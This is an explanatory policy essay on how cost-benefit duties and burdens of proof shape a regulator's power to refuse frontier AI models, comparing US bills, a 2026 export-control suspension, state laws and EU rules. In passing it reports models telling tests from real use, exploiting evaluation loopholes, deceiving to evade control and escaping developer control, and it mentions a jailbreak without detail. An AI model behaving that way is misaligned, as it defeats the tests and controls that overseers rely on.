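# Cost-benefit duties and the proof a regulator needs to refuse a frontier AI model

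## What refusing a model means and who has to prove what

Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs of a measure with its benefits, in money where possible. Many governments require regulators to do this before they act. In the United States, an executive order by President Clinton has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson of Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science. British departments have comparable duties. These duties developed around problems like air pollution and workplace accidents, where officials can usually count past illnesses and injuries. The method is less suited to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. The harm officials fear most from them is a catastrophe that a model causes or helps someone cause, and there are few or no past cases to count. The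 benefits already appear in company accounts and in the daily work of millions of users. Whether a duty to weigh the two makes it harder for a government to keep a dangerous model off the market depends on what the law requires a regulator to prove, and to whom.

A refusal is any official decision that keeps a model off the market or takes it off. It may be a denied approval, a restriction on who can use the model, or a suspension of a model already in use, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a range from unrestricted release to no release, and thought that release with added safeguards might be the right answer in many cases. Restricting a model gives up fewer of its benefits than banning it, so the degree of refusal affects the cost-benefit calculation.

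### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and safety cases

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so the definition has to include models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous, and a regulator will often have to judge a possible danger. The group conceded that its definition was too imprecise for regulatory use.

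Legislators have defined frontier models by something they can measure, the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Risk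 from information that is publicly available in much the same form does not count.

Some scholars use "catastrophic" for harms far above the minimum of fifty casualties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), for example, discusses human extinction. The word therefore covers harms that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million, which makes a great difference to any calculation that multiplies the size of a harm by its probability.

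A safety case, a standard tool in dangerous industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Under the definition in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the developer has to show that its product stays below maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator. This kind of safety case doesn't cover the model's benefits, so if the law requires nothing else from the developer, those benefits can affect the decision only through the choice of threshold.

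Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases are adequate yet. They argue that much of this work treats a model as safe to release because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it at the end of development, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. Tests have also become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous capability before release.

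### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who decides on such evidence can make a false refusal, blocking a model that was safe enough, or a false approval, allowing one that was not. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy as a whole, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

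The two errors are not equally visible. A refusal causes immediate losses, and the people who bear them know who they are. The developer loses sales, and businesses that built products on the model have to rebuild them. They can put a figure on their losses and have every reason to, so someone will. That figure does not show that the refusal was false, because a correct refusal costs them just as much.

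A false approval can stay hidden. If a model has a one in a hundred chance of contributing to a catastrophe during its first year, about ninety-nine of every hundred approvals like it will pass without incident and look like sound decisions. Writers on drug regulation often describe the opposite pattern, in which the patient injured by an approved drug is visible, while those who died waiting for a good drug seldom knew they were waiting. The difference comes largely from frequency. A drug that injures one patient in a thousand will injure many people within a year of approval, which exposes the mistake. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, the false approval becomes visible only if the catastrophe happens. It is then the most visible error of all, but it is too late to change the decision.

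### Burden of proof, standard of proof, standard of review

When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends heavily on three legal rules that are easy to confuse. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof is how strong that party's evidence must be; "more likely than not" is a fairly low standard and near-certainty a high one. The standard of review applies later, if a company challenges the regulator's decision in court, and determines how closely the court examines it.

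The same trial result can keep a model off the market or let it go on sale, depending on who has the burden of proof. In an invented example, a law forbids any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by more than 20 percentage points. Testers give the model to 20 novices and only an internet connection to 20 others. Nine succeed with the model and six without it, a difference of 15 points. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 points of hindrance to about 45 points of help. The trial therefore cannot show with 95 per cent confidence either that the model exceeds the limit or that it stays within it. The model goes on sale if the regulator has the burden of proof and stays off the market if the developer does.

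If the standard is lowered to "more likely than not", the developer wins whichever side carries the burden, because a rough calculation from the trial, starting from no prior opinion, gives about a 63 per cent chance that the true effect is below 20 points. The burden therefore matters most when the standard is demanding, since a wide range of evidence then leaves neither side able to prove its point. Evidence about frontier models tends to fall in that range.

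A court reviewing the regulator's decision under a deferential standard would ask whether a reasonable official could have interpreted the trial as this one did, and it might uphold either outcome. A court applying a more searching standard might ask why nobody ran a larger trial.

Developers have sometimes acted as if the burden of proof were theirs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some researchers want the law to place the burden on developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers be responsible for demonstrating safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme that begins with companies notifying the government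 of large training runs. The scheme might then require a structured case that each run is acceptably safe, and could eventually require advance approval, as for rocket launches.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to act against grave and irreversible harm. In that form, the principle mainly affects the standard of proof, letting officials act on weaker evidence than they would otherwise need. A government could adopt it and still leave the burden of proof on the regulator.

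### Why the benefits of AI appear as costs

A cost-benefit analysis of a refusal counts the effects of refusing the model. The good the model would do, such as the hours it would save a programmer, counts as a cost because refusing the model gives it up. Economists call these losses forgone benefits. A lower chance of catastrophe counts as a benefit. An official who reports that "the benefits are uncertain" is therefore talking about the danger, and "large costs" may mean that the model is very useful.

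To express deaths in dollars, officials use the value of a statistical life, which converts small reductions in the risk of death into money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure comes from choices about small risks to individuals and does not price any particular person. Applying it to the sudden death of a million people stretches it well beyond those choices.

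A refusal passes if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the forgone benefits. Suppose that keeping a model off the market for three months forgoes $300 million in benefits and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, and that each life is valued at $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, the refusal is worth $500,000 and fails. If it would kill a million, the refusal is worth $10 billion and passes by a factor of more than thirty. If the refusal lowers the chance of that larger catastrophe by only one in 100,000, it is worth $100 million and fails. Only the reduction caused by the refusal counts, so the benefit could be close to zero if a rival model with the same dangerous ability is still on sale.

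The cost-benefit calculation depends on a probability that cannot be estimated from past records. History and theory reveal at least part of the range of possible disasters in finance or public health, but for frontier AI, according to *Dark Speculation* (2025), nobody can even list all the relevant events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and struggles with harms that are hard to quantify. It bases this on a general risk-management standard from 2019, and the same passage describes the method's suitability for frontier AI as largely untested. Analysts can work without the probability, for example by using break-even analysis, which asks how large the risk would have to be for the benefits of refusal to justify its costs. Still, a regulator who cannot estimate the probability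 will have to weigh costs in dollars against benefits described only in words.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

Critics suspect that such a table favours approval. The weaker claim is that a cost-benefit duty adds work and delay to a refusal, and the stronger claim is that it makes refusal legally or politically impossible unless the regulator can put a number on the risk.

A cost-benefit analysis takes time, and the effect of the delay depends on whether the model is on the market in the meantime. If a developer needs approval before release, the model stays off the market until the analysis is done, so delay favours caution. If a developer may release without approval and the regulator has to step in, the model stays on sale until the analysis is done. The weak form therefore has real force against suspensions but much less against a system of prior approval.

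The strong form predates AI. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the White House budget office that cost-benefit analysis is inherently biased towards underestimating benefits and overstating costs. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* went further and objected that the office's proposed guidelines wrongly made the analysis "determinative", at the expense of good judgement and of laws in which Congress had often put human life ahead of cost. Both were advocacy groups arguing against draft guidance, so their comments are better evidence of what opponents feared than of what the guidance later did. The analysis can also help a regulator. As the example above shows, an official who can defend even a small probability of a very large loss has a strong argument for refusal.

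Much depends on how strict the duty is. A regulator that only has to estimate costs and benefits can still refuse a model whatever the estimate shows. A cost test removes that freedom by permitting a measure only if its benefits justify its costs. The strong form is therefore plausible on its face under a cost test, but under a duty to estimate, something else has to make an unfavorable estimate block the refusal. Across both kinds of duty, the bar to a refusal could rise in four places.

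A refusal can be blocked or delayed at three stages. The first is the regulator's own analysis, where staff who expect a fight may abandon, or never propose, a refusal they cannot support with figures. The second is review inside government. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, examines significant federal rules and the analyses behind them, and it can hold up a draft before any court has found fault with it. The third is the courts, where a company that loses money from a refusal can challenge it. Judges may treat an unquantified danger as a flaw in the regulator's reasoning, or they may accept an honest explanation of why no figure exists.

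The wording of the statute constrains everyone involved. It can determine whether a cost-benefit duty applies at all. The American requirement of 1993 covers regulations, and a decision about one company's model may not count as one. The wording also sets what the regulator has to find. If the law bars a model until its developer shows that the risk is below a set limit, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. But if the law allows refusal only where the benefits of refusing justify the costs, the main issue in the case is the lack of a probability for that catastrophe.

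## Powers to stop a frontier model, in force and proposed

The United States government has already taken a frontier model off the market without a statute written for the purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 runs on the Mythos model, with safeguards meant to keep users from its strongest cybersecurity abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national. The department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad and also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, arguing that an order this broad left it no choice. Its less powerful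 models stayed available.

The order therefore worked as a complete suspension, although on paper it shut out only one class of users. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the controls ended on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials told the company that they had acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. Kahn's report gives the officials' side only through Anthropic, so their evidence is hard to judge.

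Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed Mythos's cyber abilities in only one specific instance. It added that the same technique would elicit similar capabilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a standard this strict would stop almost every new release. If true, the claim about other models most weakens the case for refusal, because a refusal reduces risk only to the extent that people cannot get the same help elsewhere, but the claim rests on Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts.

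The order came without published reasons, so outsiders could only guess at the motive. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The suspicion of a legal attack followed an earlier conflict. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply chain risk. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own marketing, which had presented Mythos as too dangerous for broad release.

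Neither Kahn's report nor the October press accounts of the episode mention a government estimate of what the suspension would cost, or a lawsuit against it. Anthropic's lawsuit under way in June concerned the Pentagon's label. A challenge to the directive would have been difficult in any case, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the provisions under which companies normally sue federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. The executive order on cost-benefit analysis did not apply either, because it governs regulations and the directive was an instruction to one company. The department used a power that is not subject to cost-benefit duties and did not have to prove anything in public, so the June case is not evidence that those duties block refusals.

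### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

Congress was already working on a replacement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, a few days after Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The sponsors then split the draft into eleven bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

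Its definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk closely follow California's SB 53. The thresholds are the same, at 10^26 training operations for a frontier model and more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident for catastrophic risk. Losses in share value, even from a stock market crash, do not count as property damage.

The bill's safety standard is itself a cost-benefit test. The sponsors call it "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when its safeguards are adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Private verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would apply this standard under licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only developers with more than $5 billion in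 revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its review would include models that the company uses only internally.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the regulator has to show that a restriction's benefits justify its costs, and being unable to estimate the probability of harm counts against the restriction. The FRONTIER Act benchmark reverses this. Safeguards have to *ensure* that benefits exceed risk, so a strict verifier who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe should decline to find that the developer has met the standard. A lenient verifier could treat an unquantified danger as small and pass the model. The text does not specify which reading is right. Licence applicants would propose their own metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every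 element of the plan adequate. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after enactment, and much of the meaning of "outweigh" would depend on them.

The bill's wording also lets a verifier count benefits more broadly than harms. It doesn't define "anticipated benefits", so a verifier could include profits, time saved by users and future scientific discoveries, but the only harms that count are catastrophic risks. If a model were expected to contribute to a long series of accidents that killed ten people each, all its benefits would count and none of those deaths would. Because the test compares totals, it may also allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a mediocre one. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that kills fifty-one people counts as a $510 million loss, so a model with benefits of $1.2 billion a year could pass even if one such disaster were certain every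 year.

Economists would also object that cost-benefit analysis is normally used to judge whether one more precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that loss. The safeguard is clearly worth its cost, but the model meets the benchmark without it because $10 billion exceeds $2 billion. A regulator who relied only on the benchmark would have no ground for requiring the safeguard. The Under Secretary could still require it through the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks that the bill also calls for.

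Verifiers would have reason to be careful about approving models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill has no penalty for verifiers who are too strict. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so one known for being strict may find few clients. Rules on conflicts of interest are supposed to limit that pressure.

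Failing the benchmark would not in itself take a model off the market, and no clause expressly forbids a company to keep selling one that does. The verifier would recommend corrections, the developer would have fourteen days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. All of this would go to the Under Secretary. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to conduct such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misreporting.

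The benchmark does affect one route to a refusal. If a verifier determines that a model falls short of the benchmark "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A verifier that saw an imminent danger but judged the benefits greater would therefore have no duty to refer. However, the Secretary can act without a referral and is then not bound by the benefit test.

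### Emergency orders and their burden of proof

The FRONTIER Act's power to refuse a model is in section 8, which allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the supporting facts and main reasons, but does not have to estimate a probability, weigh the model's benefits or show that a milder measure would fail. The power covers every developer above the 10^26 threshold, including those too small to need a verifier.

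The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is less demanding than the word "imminent" suggests. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, this requires the Secretary to show that the danger exists now, even if the disaster may be years away. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The dispute matters because evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon seldom shows when anyone will try.

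The Secretary may first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow this. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same conduct without materially different facts. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the current facts each time.

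Under these limits, a refusal lapses and the model returns unless the government acts. A developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. If the government needs months of testing to understand a new capability, it would have to defend its order with what it had learned in six weeks.

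At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a company suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If courts adopted it here, the Secretary could meet the burden with evidence like the inconclusive laboratory trial in the earlier example, provided that a reasonable person could believe the danger was real. Officials would also only have to show a risk. The hearing protects the developer less than a trial would, since the Secretary may have picked the officer who runs it.

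A smaller rule on technical evidence may discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for judging such risks. A full finding must include a technical assessment that applies those methods, but only if they have been published. A department that wanted to keep its freedom of action would therefore have reason to publish nothing, though developers trying to comply would need the methods.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary who suspended a model for six weeks and then let the order lapse might never have to defend it in court. The June suspension would have fitted within those six weeks. The public might also learn little, because the duty to publish covers final orders, renewals and rescissions but not provisional orders. Congress would receive a copy of each provisional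 order within three days.

Once a final order exists, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the burden shifts to the developer. The court may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, the deferential standard American courts usually apply to agencies. A temporary stay is subject to the same condition. Normally a judge considering a stay also weighs the company's irreparable losses and the public interest, and a developer would raise lost revenue and stranded customers at that point. Under the bill, those losses alone would not be enough to pause an order, however large they were. The bill does not address whether a court could find an order arbitrary because the Secretary ignored its costs.

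The Secretary can match an order to the danger, for example by restricting certain users or uses or by requiring certain safeguards, and must lift any part of the order that the risk no longer justifies. This works as a modest proportionality rule and limits what users lose. But unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a single refusal could add to those losses by holding back a company's next generation of models.

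The bill gives no one a way to force the Secretary to act. A verifier's referral is "for consideration", and the Secretary may disregard the Under Secretary, who leads the technical office. American courts also generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce. A judge could therefore review a mistaken refusal, but almost certainly not a mistaken failure to act. Because section 8 uses "may" throughout, an official who wanted to protect the economy could decline to issue an order, so costs can influence whether anyone uses the power even though they are not part of the legal test for a refusal.

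### Would the bill have prevented the June suspension?

The sponsors wrote section 8 to be the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. This would not rule out a repeat of June, because the prohibition covers only actions taken on that ground. The June letter referred to a national security concern without details, and a future Secretary could write the same letter, avoid the word "catastrophic", and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. The developer would then have to prove the officials' real reason.

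If the Commerce Department had used section 8 instead, it would have had to name the acts or circumstances that created the danger and link the jailbreak to a possible loss on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. On Anthropic's description, it is doubtful that one narrow jailbreak could meet that test, and the government has not published its own description. The argument about GPT-5.5 would not have helped the company under the bill's exclusion for risks from information available elsewhere, because the other source cannot itself be a foundation model. A developer would have a better chance under the weapons clause, which covers only assistance that is "not publicly available" and does not rule out rival models as a public source.

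Advocates of stricter regulation had mixed reactions to the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as better than the June draft but still inadequate. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far but objected that it would displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready.

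### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

In October Anthropic began circulating its own bill, the AEGIS Act. The company confirmed this on 16 October after Politico reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but a shorter list of dangers. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, as under the House bill.

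The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who can order a model stopped. Under the Act, the Secretary gives the order and the developer can go to court afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, which would stay in use until the judge agreed. Every other agency would lose the power to suspend a model. As Baker Botts describes it, this restriction applies whatever the reason for the suspension, so it would do more than the FRONTIER Act to prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

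Having to go to court first need not cause much delay, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but it changes what officials must prove. They would have to persuade a judge to issue the order, whereas a judge reviewing the Secretary's own order for arbitrariness asks whether the Secretary's reasons are coherent. In ordinary injunction cases, judges also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Unless the statute set its own standard, the developer could argue that its lost sales and the disruption to its customers are reasons to leave the model running, and the government might be unable to quantify the danger it cited in response. The draft contains no cost test, but this balancing could introduce one.

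An Anthropic spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the draft would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. Its defenders can also point to June, when a company lost two products because of a letter that gave no details. Critics, as The News International reported, consider the thresholds high and note that a company subject to the law wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His judgement seems right on the question of proof, since evidence that would support a provisional order under section 8 might not convince a judge to take a model off the market.

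Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in an outline of possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. It also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. Mandatory thresholds would shift part of the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that they had met them before proceeding, while a fixed waiting period would require no proof from anyone.

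### The Senate draft and proposals for a ban

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. On 15 September the terms were still under debate, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors to test products. They were also discussing a role for the federal courts in blocking a release, and the company could challenge the block.

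A duty to prove reasonable care would put the initial burden on the developer, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A well-known test in American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If courts applied that test to the Senate bill, cost-benefit reasoning would decide what a developer had to do, and the lack of a figure for that probability would be a problem for the developer as well as the government. A company could argue that nobody can show an expensive safeguard is worthwhile, and the Secretary could reply that the company has to show its precautions are enough.

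Other members of Congress would leave costs out of the decision. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Under such a ban, Congress weighs costs and benefits once for all models, and officials need not prove anything about a particular model. A narrower bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan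 bill* (2026).

### Where the bills stand after the November elections

None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. In September, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still lacked comprehensive federal AI legislation. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

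Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes include more incident reporting and new audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems. Accounts of the revision mention no change to the benefit test or the emergency orders. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet public.

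The Senate talks face a change of leadership in January, when Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A bipartisan House group announced another outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The Sanders and Casar bills were in committee, and nobody had introduced Anthropic's draft.

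President Trump remains the main obstacle to new legislation. He said in September that existing authorities were sufficient, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. With every Democrat in favour, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a kill-switch provision may be among the few that could attract that much support. Until a bill passes, export controls remain the one power federal officials have shown they can use to stop a frontier model.

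### State laws

The states have legislated faster, but mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives no California official the power to approve a model or order one off the market. A developer that released a dangerous model while following its published framework would not be breaking the framework duty.

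New York came closer to a refusal rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Disputes over whether a risk was "unreasonable" would have involved the model's benefits, much as under the Senate draft. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and moved the law towards California's approach. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 appears to belong to the same group. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names it with the California and New York laws as a target of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. The clause covers state rules on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and that list does not include a power to halt models.

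Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, still matters for refusals because states might pass new laws. Where a rule concerns catastrophic risk, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from making certification or other outside approval a condition of release. A state could not then build a licensing system on independent audits. Trahan's November revision would make the clause a floor, so stricter state laws would stand. A state legislature could then place the burden of proof on developers even if Congress did not.

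### The European Commission's power to restrict models

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has held this power, which covers frontier models, since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

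The threshold is less precise than in the American bills. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, an evaluation of the model must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 93 does not repeat those words for a recall, which must meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. It sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require harm to be imminent. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of restricting the model.

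Article 93 does not require the Commission to estimate costs and benefits, but the EU treaties bind every EU institution to the principle of proportionality. Under that principle, a measure must be able to achieve its aim, there must be no less burdensome measure that would be enough, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Before recalling a model, the Commission would therefore have to explain why added safeguards or a partial restriction would not be enough, and the provider's losses would be relevant. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, a 2002 judgment on antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court called cost-benefit analysis a particular expression of proportionality where officials manage risks. The court upheld the ban, although the science on the danger was incomplete.

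The text of European law therefore gives costs more weight than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does, but European officials may face a lighter burden of proof because they need not predict a disaster of a given size. A provider can also challenge a Commission decision before the EU courts. The Commission must give the provider the exact grounds for any measure and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond. In June, as far as published accounts show, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic neither.

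The table compares these powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Power | Who decides | Who carries the burden | Threshold | Do costs count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 (in force) | Commerce Department | No burden in any public proceeding | National security concern, with no published limit | No duty to weigh them |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier's benchmark (bill) | Licensed private verifier | Leans towards the developer, whose safeguards must "ensure" the result | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, the test itself weighs the model's benefits |
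| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary at the hearing, with "adequate evidence"; developer in court | Imminent catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not in the legal test, though the Secretary may choose not to act |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce Department | Same figures, limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control | Possibly, if the judge balances hardships |
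| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (under negotiation) | Secretary of Commerce, with a possible role for the courts | Developer, to show reasonable precautions; unsettled for blocking a release | "Reasonable" steps, not yet defined | Probably, through the meaning of "reasonable" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Congress, then a new department | No proof about individual models during the pause | Training with at least 10^25 operations | No |
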